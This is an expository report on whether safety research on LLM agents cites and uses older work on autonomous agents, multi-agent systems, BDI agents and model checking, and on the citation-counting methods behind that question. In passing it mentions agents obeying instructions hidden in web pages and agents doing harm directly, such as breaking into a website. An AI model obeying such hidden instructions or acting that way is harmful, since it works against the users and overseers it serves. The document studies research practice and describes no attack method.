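# How papers on the safety of LLM agents cite pre-2020 research on agents and verification

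## The older research, and what a citation to it can show

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by predicting how a passage will continue. An LLM agent is a system in which such a model chooses and carries out a sequence of actions, usually by calling software tools. An agent asked to fix a faulty program may open the files, edit them, run the tests, read the error messages and try again, with nobody approving each step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, identifies this ability to act as the important difference between agents and earlier generative models. It matters for safety because an agent can do harm directly, for example by breaking into a website, whereas a chatbot often does harm through a user who acts on its output,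 according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 30 deployed products.

The word "agent" is much older than LLM agents. Mainstream artificial intelligence researchers began working on agent design in the mid to late 1980s, and *Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) surveyed a field that was already crowded. That field now has its own conference, journal and programming platforms. In the same decades, other computer scientists developed model checking, an automatic way to determine whether a system can ever reach a forbidden state. "Older agent and verification research" here means work first published before 2020 on autonomous agents, multi-agent systems, belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents or model checking.

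Several recent papers argue that researchers on LLM agents neglect this work. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) argues that "agentic AI" is largely a new name for established concepts and hides decades of research. In *Contemporary Agent Technology*, Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) warn against wasting effort on problems that the older field has already addressed. In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-agent Mark*, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) complain that much of the new literature adopts the older vocabulary without the principles behind it. Wooldridge co-authored the La Malfa paper, and Bădică and colleagues say that such concerns come from within the multi-agent community. The critics therefore have a stake in the matter, though they may still be right. One way to check is to measure how often safety papers on LLM agents cite the older work, and whether they use what they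 cite.

### Safety papers about LLM agents

Four kinds of paper count as safety papers. Benchmarks set agents a fixed collection of tasks and record how often the agents do something unsafe. Threat surveys collect and classify known attacks and defences. Papers on monitoring and enforcement present software that watches what an agent does and blocks actions that break a rule. Governance papers, such as *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, deal with documentation, accountability and regulation.

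A paper counts here only if its subject is agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) likewise excludes work on LLM safety that has no agentic context. This rule admits a study of whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page, but not a study of whether a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison.

### Four older literatures

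Wooldridge and Jennings start from what they call a weak notion of agency, which they expected to cause little dispute. It defines an agent as a computer system, usually software, with four properties. The agent is autonomous, which means it runs without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions and internal state. It has social ability, so it can interact with other agents and perhaps with people. It is reactive, perceiving its environment and responding to changes in good time. It is also proactive, taking the initiative towards a goal instead of only responding.

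Wooldridge and Jennings give the example of a "softbot", an idea they take from Etzioni and colleagues. A softbot issues some commands to a computer's operating system to change things and others to find out what has changed. Apart from the language model, that is a fair description of a present-day coding agent. Wooldridge and Jennings also describe a stronger notion of an agent, which has the four properties and is also described or built by its designers in mental terms such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. They worried that "agent" might become a "noise" term without some discussion of definitions.

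Since the 1980s, research on multi-agent systems has examined how autonomous programs communicate, coordinate and compete. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) includes roles, norms, organisational structures and verified communication among its subjects, and argues that many risks come from agents acting together rather than from any single agent.

One concrete idea from this field is the structured message. In the agent-communication languages of the 1990s, a message has separate fields for the sender, receiver and content, and a label for the kind of speech act, such as a request, promise, refusal or statement of fact. The label lets a simple program check whether a reply is appropriate. A request should be answered with an acceptance or a refusal, so the program can detect a missing answer without interpreting the content. LLM agents commonly write to each other in ordinary sentences. Bădică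 and colleagues grant that this is far more flexible, but they point out that natural language is ambiguous, and that designers of the formal languages were trying to prevent the misreadings that ambiguity causes.

BDI agents are programs designed around the stronger notion of agency. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) traces the design to the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of human planning and to a logic by Rao and Georgeff. Beliefs are the agent's information about the world, which may be partial or false. Desires are the outcomes it aims for, which may conflict. Intentions are the desires it has chosen to pursue, which must be consistent with one another.

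The program runs in a loop. It revises its beliefs based on new observations, generates possible goals from the updated beliefs and its current intentions, and filters out the goals it cannot realistically achieve. The remaining goals become intentions, and the program selects a plan for each. In most implementations, a programmer has written the plans in advance.

The key idea is commitment. A delivery robot that intends to take a parcel to the third floor keeps that intention until it has a reason to reconsider, such as a completed delivery, a broken lift or a cancellation by the recipient. It does not weigh all its desires again at every corridor. A robot that reconsiders too often wastes time and may leave every task half done, while one that reconsiders too rarely carries on with tasks that no longer have a point. The designer has to set this balance explicitly, as a rule in the program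 that anyone can inspect.

Model checking comes from a different part of computer science. An engineer writes a precise model of a system, listing its possible states and the steps between them, and specifies a property that the system must always satisfy. An algorithm then searches every reachable state. If it finds a violation, it returns the steps that lead there. Otherwise, the property holds for the model.

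Suppose the property is that an office agent never sends an e-mail after reading a confidential file unless a manager has approved it. Three yes-or-no facts matter (file read, approval given, e-mail sent), so there are at most eight states, and a person could check them on paper. Each further yes-or-no fact doubles the number, and twenty facts give more than a million combinations. Much of the research on model checking deals with that growth. Runtime verification, a related but less demanding method, checks a single run of a system against a formal property as the run happens, and gives no assurance about unmonitored runs.

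Current policy documents use "verification" in a wider sense, which can mislead anyone who searches for the word. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses it for any assessment of whether a system works as specified, and its section on verification includes multi-agent red-teaming, in which testers attack a group of agents to find faults. Red-teaming can reveal faults but, unlike an exhaustive search, cannot establish that there are none. A paper may therefore discuss verification at length and have no connection with model checking.

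### Citing share and reference share

Two measures describe how much a group of papers cites an older literature. The citing share is the percentage of papers that cite at least one work from that literature. The reference share is the percentage of the group's combined references that go to it.

The citing share and the reference share can differ greatly. If every paper has 100 references and two of them are to older agent research, the citing share is 100% and the reference share is 2%. Reports that every paper cites the older research and that 98% of references go elsewhere would both be correct.

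The citing share and the reference share can also move in opposite directions. Suppose a second group has ten papers with 100 references each, and one paper devotes 40 references to the older work while the other nine cite none of it. Compared with the first group, the citing share has dropped to 10% and the reference share has doubled to 4%. Readers need both figures to see that a single specialized paper accounts for all the citations to older work in this group.

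Both measures depend on the type of paper studied. Longer reference lists raise the citing share, since each added reference is another chance to cite an older work. Surveys lower the reference share by design. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* has 116 surveyed papers, all from January 2021 or later, and 70 background references. Even if every background reference predated 2020, older work of all kinds would make up at most 38% of the list. A low reference share in a survey of recent attacks is therefore weak evidence of neglect, while a complete absence of older agent work from the background references would be stronger evidence.

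### Perfunctory and substantive citation

Neither measure shows what a citation is for. A citation is perfunctory if the paper's reasoning would be the same without it, as with a reference attached to a definition or a line of history. A citation is substantive if the paper uses, tests or disputes a method, result or argument from the cited work.

The distinction goes back to *Some Results on the Function and Quality of Citations* (Moravcsik and Murugesan, 1975), which classified the 575 references in 30 articles on theoretical high-energy physics to examine whether citation counts could measure scientific quality. It classed a reference as "organic" if the citing article needed it and "perfunctory" if the reference merely acknowledged that related work existed. It also recorded whether the citing article built on the cited work or offered an alternative to it, whether it confirmed or disputed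 the work, and whether the reference was redundant.

Moravcsik and Murugesan concluded that there were "serious doubts" about citations as a sign of quality. Their main result was the share of citations that were perfunctory, which *Accumulation of Knowledge in Para-Scientific Areas* (2018) gives as 41% and Kunnath, Pride and colleagues (2021) give as 40%, with 33% redundant.

Chubin and Moitra, also writing in 1975, divided citations differently, into six categories that *Scaling In, Not Up?* (2026) reproduces. Their perfunctory category is for papers "referred to as related to the reported research without additional comment". Two other categories are for papers cited as partly or completely wrong. Those citations count as substantive under the definition above, because an author has to engage with a result to dispute it.

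*Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field* (2016) separates "essential" citations from "positioning" ones, which place a paper in a wider context, and treats both as necessary. Authors use positioning citations to identify with earlier work and motivate their own. A perfunctory citation is therefore legitimate, but it is poor evidence that anyone used the cited work.

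Murugesan and Moravcsik (1978), in *Variation of the nature of citation measures with journals and scientific specialties*, tested whether their scheme for classifying citations was reproducible and reported that the tests strengthened it. They also found differences between specialties and between regions of the world. Bornmann and Daniel (2008), in *What do citation counts measure?*, judged the results of studies of citing behaviour "scarcely reliable", because the studies differ widely in design and other researchers can hardly replicate them. However, they did not think citing was so haphazard that citation counts lose all value as a measure of impact.

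A survey across six science and humanities fields gave a similar picture to the physics study. Respondents rated more than 60% of their citations as having had a minor or very minor influence on their article, Times Higher Education reported. None of these percentages is a baseline for computer science in the 2020s, but they suggest that a large share of perfunctory citations is normal. Finding a large share among citations to older agent research would therefore not by itself show that this research gets unusually shallow treatment.

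Citation counts can be especially misleading for famous texts. Smith traced citations to Vannevar Bush's 1945 essay "As We May Think" to see how it had influenced the design of information retrieval systems, and found in 1980 that many of the citing documents mentioned it only in passing. A raw count would have included these as if they showed influence. To find out what an author took from a text, if anything, one has to read the sentence around the citation and check how the text is used in the rest of the paper.

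### Rules for reading a reference list

A search found no published study that counts how often safety papers on LLM agents cite the older research. The evidence here therefore comes from large-scale citation counts in nearby fields, the search rules of surveys, hand counts of reference lists, readings of citing sentences, and comparisons of the content of old and new work. The hand counts were made for this report, and each is given with the number of papers read. They describe only those papers and are not estimates for the field.

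A work counts as older if it first appeared in 2019 or earlier. Each older work goes into one of the four literatures or into "other". The count includes only reference lists that are readable in full. A textbook is dated by its first edition, whatever date the citing paper gives.

The rule of dating a book by its first edition is there because of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard textbook that presents the whole subject as the design of agents. It first came out in 1995, but its fourth edition is dated 2020, and authors tend to cite the newest edition. Going by the printed date would count this older classic as recent work. A small drawback of the rule is that a citation to material new in the fourth edition will count as older.

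*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, for example, has 139 references, of which 19 count as older. Eight of the 19 concern agents: three works by Pattie Maes, Wooldridge and Jennings's survey, Jennings on agent-based software engineering, Franklin and Graesser's taxonomy, Rao and Georgeff on BDI agents, and Russell and Norvig. Going by printed dates, 18 would count as older and seven of those would concern agents. The other eleven of the 19 are classed as "other": three on cybernetics, one on philosophy of mind by Daniel Dennett, a textbook on reinforcement learning, and six on the documentation, interpretability and ethics of AI. None is on model checking. Because the paper cites older agent research, it counts in full towards the citing share for that field, and its reference share is just under 6%.

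All eight agent works are cited in a single paragraph, on how definitions of "agent" differ across fields. In that paragraph, Staufer and colleagues decline to choose among the definitions and say that they will combine elements of existing ones. For their working criteria (autonomy, goal complexity, environmental interaction and generality), they cite works from 2023 to 2025. The criteria include no counterpart to social ability, one of the four marks of an agent in 1995. On this evidence the eight citations look perfunctory, though the older ideas may have reached the criteria through the recent papers, and a reference list cannot show whether they did.

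## What large citation counts show about AI papers and older work

Six searches on 6 December 2026, four of the preprint server arXiv and two of the wider web, found no published count of how often papers on LLM agents cite the older research. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025), the nearest result, counts the papers that successive generations of agent research produced, but not the citations between them. The searches could have missed a count in a thesis or in the appendix of a survey.

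However, researchers have counted citations on a large scale in nearby parts of AI. Some counts measure the age of the works that AI papers cite. Others measure how often researchers in one area cite, or write papers with, researchers in a neighbouring area. Both are relevant to how papers on LLM agents cite earlier agent research, because that research is old and a largely separate community produced it.

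### The age of references

Natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, has the longest series of such counts. In *Forgotten Knowledge*, Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023) collected the references of about 71,500 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP research. They measured a citation's age as the number of years between the cited paper and the citing paper. The average age was about six years, and 62% of cited papers dated from the five years before the citing paper. One-year-old papers were cited most often, and the number of citations halved with roughly every four additional years of age.

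The share of references at least ten years old peaked at about 30% in 2014 and fell to about 17.5% in 2021. Singh and colleagues attribute the drop to the surge in the number of papers and to the arrival of deep learning. They also found that reference lists grew by 42% over the same seven years, so the number of old works per paper fell by only roughly a sixth, while their share fell by more than two fifths. For example, a typical list of 20 references in 2014 would have included about six old works, and by 2021 it would have grown to about 28 references, including five old works. Most of the drop in share came from authors adding recent references, which lowers the share even if a paper still cites the same classic work.

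Singh and colleagues use "citational amnesia" to mean a failure to cite enough good, relevant work from the past. Their figures show only the age of the cited work, and they say they cannot measure amnesia itself, because only an expert can judge what is enough, relevant or good.

Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, checked whether NLP was unusual. They got the reference lists of about 300,000 arXiv papers, posted between 2013 and 2022 in 15 fields, from Semantic Scholar, a free database of scientific literature. Some of their averages follow.

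| Field | Mean age of references in 2013 (years) | Mean age in 2022 (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 17.6 | 7.2 |
| Machine learning | 10.9 | 7.6 |
| NLP | 10.9 | 6.2 |
| Computer vision | 9.5 | 5.9 |
| Cryptography and security | 9.7 | 7.6 |
| Data structures and algorithms | 13.0 | 14.2 |
| Particle physics | 10.3 | 13.7 |
| Partial differential equations | 14.9 | 17.2 |

Averaged over the four AI fields in the first rows, the mean age fell from above 12 years to below 7. Starting in 2013 overstates the decline a little, because the figure for artificial intelligence dropped from 17.6 years to 12.2 a year later. If the series begins in 2014, the average falls from 10.3 to 6.7 years, or about a third instead of nearly a half. That is still a large change, and the mean age rose in established fields such as algorithms and particle physics. In security, where many papers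 on attacks against LLM agents appear, the mean age fell by 22%.

The first series ends in 2021 and the second in 2022, before most research on LLM agents existed. By 2020 the decline had nearly stopped (the NLP figure was 6.3 years in 2020 and 6.15 in 2022). Nguyen and Eger thought the figure might soon stop falling, although they expected ChatGPT to push it down further in 2023.

*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) gives more recent figures for three small areas that have much in common with research on LLM agents. These are reward models, which score another model's answers during training; evaluation metrics, which score a finished system's answers to measure its quality; and "LLM-as-a-judge", the practice of asking a language model to do the scoring. Among papers published in 2025, the average cited work was 3.6 years old for reward models, 3.8 for LLM-as-a-judge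 and 5.0 for evaluation metrics. In the reward-model papers, 62% of citations were to work less than two years old.

These numbers do not continue the earlier series, because papers in a young research area cite mostly recent work in any period, and the search for LLM-as-a-judge returned only 43 papers in the latest year. They do suggest that papers on LLM agents, another young area, will also cite mostly recent work. If the average reference in a 2025 paper dates from 2021 or 2022, work from before 2020 is already a minority of the references, whatever its subject.

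### Growth or forgetting

Nguyen and Eger think the references are young because a field that grows quickly has more new work to cite, not because it has forgotten older work. A small calculation shows how much growth alone can lower the age of references. It uses a null model, which estimates what the reference lists would look like if there were no preference for new work.

Suppose a literature doubles in size every *D* years and authors pick their references evenly from all of it. The literature is now 2^(*a*/*D*) times as large as it was *a* years ago, so work more than *a* years old makes up 2^(−*a*/*D*) of the literature and the same share of the references. For a paper written at the start of 2026, work first published in 2019 or earlier is at least six years old. If the literature doubles every two years, it has doubled three times in those six years, and the older work makes up one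 eighth of the references, or 12.5%. If it doubles every ten years, the share is 2^(−0.6), or 66%. The average age of the references is about 1.44 times *D*.

| Doubling time of the literature | Share of references older than six years | Mean age of references |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 12.5% | 2.9 years |
| 4 years | 35% | 5.8 years |
| 6 years | 50% | 8.7 years |
| 10 years | 66% | 14.4 years |

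Two groups of authors with exactly the same reading habits could thus differ more than fivefold in how much older work they cite.

Comparing the model with real reference lists requires a doubling time for the number of papers, and two are available for NLP. Papers in arXiv's NLP category rose from 219 in 2013 to 7,133 in 2022, doubling every 1.8 years, but some of that rise probably came from researchers starting to post preprints of work they would have published anyway. Submissions to the main NLP conferences rose from 664 to 3,378 over the same period, doubling every 3.8 years. At the slower rate, if researchers cited all papers equally regardless of age, the cited papers would have a mean age of 5.5 years and a median of 3.8. Nguyen and Eger measured a mean of 6.15 and a median of 3 for 2022, so researchers cited more very recent work and more very old work than the model predicts. The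 match is rough because growth was not steady, but it is close enough that forgetting older work can explain little of the average age.

Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Citation Amnesia*, reject the growth explanation. They sampled 1% of the papers published from 1980 to 2023 in each of 20 fields, using OpenAlex, an open database of about 240 million papers. Citation of older work had fallen from its peak by 12.8% in NLP, 5.5% in machine learning, 4.6% in linguistics and 2.8% in mathematics, and the average over all 20 fields was down 2.2%. Their best evidence is the decline outside AI. Linguistics, for example, has had no boom like that of machine learning, so something else must have changed there. They suggest pressure to publish, reviewers who favour recent work, and the speed of preprint servers as causes.

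They also tried to remove the effect of growth directly, by dividing the mean age of a field's references by the logarithm of the number of papers it published. The decline in NLP shrank only from 12.8% to 10.4%, so they concluded that growth was not the cause.

This adjustment does not test the growth explanation, because it corrects for a field's size instead of its growth rate. In the null model, a literature that doubles every four years has references with a mean age of 5.8 years whether it contains a thousand papers or a million. Dividing that age by the logarithm of the literature's size would make the "adjusted" age fall steadily even if nobody's citation habits had changed. The adjustment should also make the decline look steeper in a growing field, but the reported decline became shallower after the adjustment. Either the recorded number of NLP papers fell, or the two percentages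 measure different quantities. Wahle and colleagues do attach the 12.8% figure to the share of references over ten years old in one place and to the mean age in another. A proper test would compare each year's mean age with the age expected from the field's growth rate.

The two studies also report opposite trends in mathematics. Nguyen and Eger found that references grew older in the one mathematical category they examined, arXiv papers on differential equations. Wahle and colleagues found that mathematicians had cited old work less since about 2017, but their sample covered everything that OpenAlex classes as mathematics, so both results may be right.

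For LLM agents, growth in the literature can explain a low reference share much more easily than a low citing share. In the fast case, only 12.5% of the literature is more than six years old. An author who picks 50 references at random from that literature still has only about one chance in 800 of picking nothing old. So if many papers cite no older work at all, growth is not the reason.

The conclusion is weaker for older research on agents and verification, which is only part of all older work. Suppose it makes up 2% of what an author writing about LLM agents might reasonably cite. If each author picked 50 references even-handedly from that pool, about 36% of papers would cite none of this research, without any neglect. If the share were 10%, only about 0.5% would cite none. Citation counts cannot supply the share, because it depends on whether agent research from the 1990s is relevant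 to a paper about, say, instructions hidden in web pages. Singh and colleagues said they could not automate that judgement of relevance.

### Citation between neighbouring research areas

Critics of LLM agent research say that it neglects older work and also ignores a neighbouring research community that is still active. The best comparison may be Gehrmann's, between reward models and evaluation metrics. Both take generated text and return a score, so one would expect the people who build them to read each other's work.

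Gehrmann took up to 300 papers per area for each year from 2021 to 2025, which gave about 10,000 citations per area per year. Gehrmann classified a cited paper as being about evaluation metrics if its title or abstract contained "metric" or "metrics", and about reward models if it contained "reward", "reinforcement" or "policy". Fewer than 10% of citations went from one area to another. Almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers were to other reward-model papers, while 15–20% of those in metrics papers were to other metrics papers. Using 100 or 200 papers a year gave similar trends.

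In reward-model papers, fewer than 10% of citations went to work in the other area, almost 40% went to work in the same area, and about half went to work that matched neither list of words. Comparing the first two shares is more informative than looking at the first alone. Even this comparison has no natural baseline, because the areas differ in size and a large area attracts more citations from everyone.

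Gehrmann also tested whether the neglected research was worth reading. A citation count cannot show this, since two fields may ignore each other without losing anything. One test used a benchmark in which reward models must identify which of two translations human raters preferred. Its designers had concluded that the difficult cases called for more sophisticated methods, but they had not tried any existing machine translation metrics. Gehrmann tried CometKiwi, a small model from 2022. It beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o on translations from English into Chinese (86 to 80) and German (68 to 61), but clearly lost on translations into English from Chinese (59 to 77) and German (59 to 71). Machine translation research therefore already had a better tool for part of the task.

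Two studies of AI safety and AI ethics are more directly about safety papers. "Safety" here mainly means research on robustness, control and catastrophic risk, and "ethics" mainly means research on fairness, accountability and present-day social harm. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They filtered these with a list of 216 keywords and then with a language model, which left 6,442 papers about safety or ethics. They labeled a paper pure safety if it matched only safety keywords, pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed if it matched both. They labeled authors in the same way, based on the papers each had written.

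Roytburg and Miller's best-known figure, 83.1%, is the share of co-authorship links that join two authors from the same camp, among authors with at least two of the selected papers. It is easy to mistake for a citation rate, but they avoided using citations because they considered them noisy and a poor signal of whether anyone absorbed the cited work.

The 83.1% calculation seems to have either dropped authors with a mixed record, who make up 51% of the network, or assigned each of them to a side. Safety authors had 73.5% of their links within their own camp, and ethics authors 68.2%. Those two numbers combine to give exactly 83.1% if every link is safety–safety, ethics–ethics or safety–ethics. If people chose their co-authors without regard to camp, about half of these links would still join members of the same camp, so the main finding is the large gap between 50% and 83.1%. Roytburg and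 Miller confirmed that this gap was not due to chance by shuffling the labels at random and recomputing the result.

They also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the safety and ethics camps. With the same shuffling of labels, the figure is still 52.9%. Most of this concentration, and the fragility it suggests, is therefore a general feature of co-authorship networks and has little to do with safety and ethics.

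Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, asked what papers in one camp do with the other camp's research, which is nearer to the question about LLM agents. They assembled 3,555 papers, of which 1,775 came from the two main conferences on AI ethics and 1,780 from an earlier collection of safety papers and the websites of 35 laboratories and researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, read each paper and scored its engagement with the other field from 1 to 4:

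1. The paper never addresses the other field.
2. It names or cites the other field in passing, for example under related work, without discussing its positions.
3. It engages with the other field's positions, or the tension between the fields is a major thread.
4. The relationship between the fields, or the other field's positions, is its central topic.

A second scale, from 1 to 4, measured integration, or how far a paper combined the two fields' concerns in one framework. The 95.4% of papers that scored 1 or 2 on both scales counted as disengaged. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 combined the two fields' concerns without discussing the other field much, 59 combined them and also discussed the other field, and 32 engaged with the other field mainly to reject it.

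Citation counts can overstate how much one field engages with another. One in four ethics papers refers to safety research, and two in five safety papers refer to ethics research. Of these, 84% of the ethics papers and 87% of the safety papers still count as disengaged, so only about 5% of papers really engage with the other field. Most of the difference comes from perfunctory citations.

The 5% should be treated as approximate. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored some of the papers themselves, their agreement with the model was moderate at first, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and revised the scores they were persuaded to change, so the later figures are not a fully independent check. They also looked at all 172 papers that the model had first placed outside the disengaged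 group, but at only 100 of the roughly 3,360 inside it. If the model had overlooked real engagement in just 3% of the unchecked papers, the number of engaged papers would rise from 163 by almost 100. Over 92% would still be disengaged, so the main conclusion would stand.

### What goes wrong when the subject is agents

None of these designs can be applied to LLM agents without changes, and the first obstacle is vocabulary. Keyword counting works for reward models and metrics because the two areas use different words. But papers on LLM agents and papers from the 1990s both use the word "agent", so a program that searches for it in the titles of cited papers would put Wooldridge and Jennings's 1995 survey in the same class as a recent LLM-agent benchmark.

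Sorting the matches by date removes the recent papers, but the rest still use "agent" in different senses. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers on AI safety, nearly all from before LLM agents became common, and found "agent" among the prominent terms, along with "control" and "explore". Those papers were about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Biologists also use the word in agent-based modelling, where they simulate many individuals, such as the animals in a population, to see how the whole behaves. A count of pre-2020 works with "agent" in the title would include all of this work as well as research on BDI agents and multi-agent systems, and would make the older agent research look better cited than it is.

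Narrower search terms have the opposite problem and miss relevant papers. "Agentic AI" misses earlier papers on LLM agents because the term came into wide use only in late 2023, as *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* acknowledges. "Verification" matches almost any kind of testing, while "model checking" misses a paper on temporal logic whose title does not contain the phrase. Gehrmann faced the same trade-off with a topic that was easier to search for. "Evaluation" would have matched nearly every AI paper, so the final list used terms that gave few false matches but missed many papers. The results came with a warning that the exact numbers are a side effect of the keywords, which would apply even more to a search for papers on agents.

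The databases also contain errors, which mostly lower the citation counts of older research. OpenAlex has documented gaps in its coverage of computer science proceedings from before 2002, when much of the agent literature appeared at conferences and workshops. Nguyen and Eger compared a random subset of Semantic Scholar's reference lists with the papers themselves. They found some references missing and others attached to the wrong paper, and these errors seemed to affect older publications more. They argue that such errors cancel out in large averages. That may be true for the mean age of all references, but errors that mainly affect old conference papers will not cancel out in a count of citations to those papers.

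Suppose a database loses one in five links to older agent research. The share of references that go to that research drops by a fifth, say from 5% to 4%, which hardly matters. A paper that cites ten older works will almost certainly keep some of those links, but a paper that cites exactly one has a 20% chance of appearing to cite none. If most safety papers cite the older research once or not at all, automatic counting will understate the share of papers that cite it by close to a fifth.

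Choosing a database with stricter standards does not help, because it leaves out many of the newer AI papers. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used Web of Science and Scopus, two commercial indexes that mainly cover peer-reviewed publications. They added 117 papers by following references from 11 influential ones, but acknowledge that preprints, where safety research often first appears, remained under-represented.

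The engagement scale would need rewriting as well. It was designed for two camps that disagree, and it gives higher scores to papers that discuss the other side's positions. On its integration scale, a paper that borrows a technique from the other field "purely as methodology" scores only 2. A safety paper might use a model checker from the 1990s to prove that an LLM agent cannot delete files, without discussing the history or views of the verification community. It would probably count as disengaged, although it depends on the older work more than any paper with a long historical introduction. For LLM agents, the upper levels of the scale would have to describe whether a paper applies, tests or disputes something from the work it cites.

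*Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling* (2026) uses a method worth copying. It measured how often papers cite their own subfield and compared the result with 1,000 versions of the data in which the subfield labels had been shuffled among articles from the same year. Because the labels are shuffled only within a year, differences in the papers' ages cannot produce the result. A similar test could measure how much more often papers from multi-agent systems conferences cite a fixed list of classic works than papers on LLM agent safety from the same year do. Using a fixed list would also avoid relying on the word "agent", but it would miss citations to less famous works.

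### How many reference lists are enough

Reading reference lists by hand avoids most of these errors but limits how many papers a study can cover. In the pilot study *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten papers on AI alignment, the part of safety research that aims to make systems pursue the goals people intend. Navaie checked whether each paper cited an independent check of its central claim, such as a replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study. None of the ten did.

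The true rate could be above zero even though the count was zero out of ten. Navaie reports a 95% Wilson interval of 0 to 27.8%. This interval is a standard way to calculate the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a small sample. When a sample of *n* papers contains no cases, the upper end is 3.84/(*n* + 3.84). If 27.8% of all alignment papers cited an independent check, ten papers drawn at random would still contain none about 4% of the time.

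Adding a few more papers lowers the upper limit only slowly. With no cases in 12 papers, the true rate could still be as high as 24%. With none in 30, the limit is 11%, and with none in 100, it is below 4%. Navaie concludes that independent verification "cannot be common" in alignment research. A ceiling of 27.8% supports this if "common" means the usual practice, but it does not show that the practice is nearly absent. The pilot also relied on a single reader, and a full study with at least 30 papers and two readers is under way.

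Estimating a rate precisely takes far more papers than ruling out a high one. The usual formula for the number of papers needed to get a margin of five percentage points either way at 95% confidence is 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/0.05², where *p* is the true rate. This number is largest when *p* is one half, at about 385 papers. With ten papers, the margin at that rate is 31 points, so a finding of five out of ten would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a fifth to four fifths.

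Reading more references per paper does not make up for having few papers. Ten papers with 100 references each contain 1,000 references, but each list reflects the habits of one group of authors. For questions about those habits, the sample size is much closer to ten than to 1,000.

The figure of 385 assumes a very large population, but some kinds of safety paper are few in number. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) identified 40 benchmarks that appeared between April 2023 and March 2026. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), using somewhat different criteria, screened 553 candidate papers and kept 80. A margin of five points would require sampling 67 papers out of 80, or 37 out of 40. Reading all of them would take little more work and would eliminate sampling error. One person could count the references in every agent safety benchmark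 paper by hand in a few weeks.

All of these margins assume that the papers were drawn at random. Choosing the best-known papers, or those whose full text is easiest to obtain, may bias the results in a way that no formula corrects. Singh and colleagues found that in NLP since about 2000, the most cited papers have drawn their references from a narrower range of years than less cited papers have. This may be because the first papers in a new area have little history of their own to cite. A small sample of famous papers on LLM agents could therefore suggest more neglect of older work than a random sample would.

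## What surveys of LLM agents search for and cite

A survey usually limits which papers are eligible in advance, using search terms, a range of years, and conditions on subject and quality. These limits can exclude a paper from the 1990s before anyone has considered whether it is relevant. A survey may therefore omit older work because of its eligibility rules, not because anyone judged the work unimportant.

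Four surveys of LLM agents publish their rules for selecting papers. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) and *From Language to Action* (Chowa, Alvi and colleagues, 2025) cover agents in general, with safety as one topic among several. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* deal with safety and security throughout.

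### How the rules remove older work

Plaat and colleagues searched Google Scholar for "Agentic LLM" and then followed the references of the papers they found, a procedure known as snowballing. This could lead to much older work. For example, a 2024 paper on LLM agents that negotiate might cite a negotiation protocol from the 1990s. But Plaat and colleagues selected only approaches based on LLMs, "excluding multi-agent work without LLMs", so they would have left out the protocol however useful it was. They did include some LLM research unrelated to agents as background, but their written rule has no similar exception for agent research that doesn't involve LLMs.

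Chowa and colleagues considered only papers published from 2023 to 2025 in highly ranked conferences and journals, and selected 108. The start date hardly matters, because all eleven of their search terms contain "LLM" or "Large Language Model", and no paper from 1995 could match them. One of the survey's seven research questions is how LLM agents "compare with classical agents", but a paper about classical agents alone could not qualify as evidence. The survey's shorter description of the same question mentions reasoning, planning and memory but omits the comparison.

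*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, by Syed and colleagues, reviews work from roughly 2018 to mid-2026, with more attention to the years after 2022. Two of its nine search terms, "autonomous agents" and "multi-agent systems", are the names of older research fields and would bring in several decades of papers without a date limit. The date range excludes most of those older papers.

Where Syed and colleagues searched may also have affected what they cited. They list four arXiv categories (artificial intelligence, language, security and machine learning), but not the separate category for multi-agent systems. They name conferences on machine learning, language and security, and leave out the older field's main conference, the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS). Their search could still have found the older research, since arXiv papers often carry several categories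 and the publishers' libraries they searched hold much of the field's output.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* searched for agent terms, including "autonomous agent" and "multi-agent", combined with security terms, including "trust". These terms would match a lot of pre-LLM research, because how one program should decide whether to trust another was a standard topic in multi-agent systems. The survey excludes that research by starting its search in January 2021 and requiring that papers specifically address the security of LLM-based agents.

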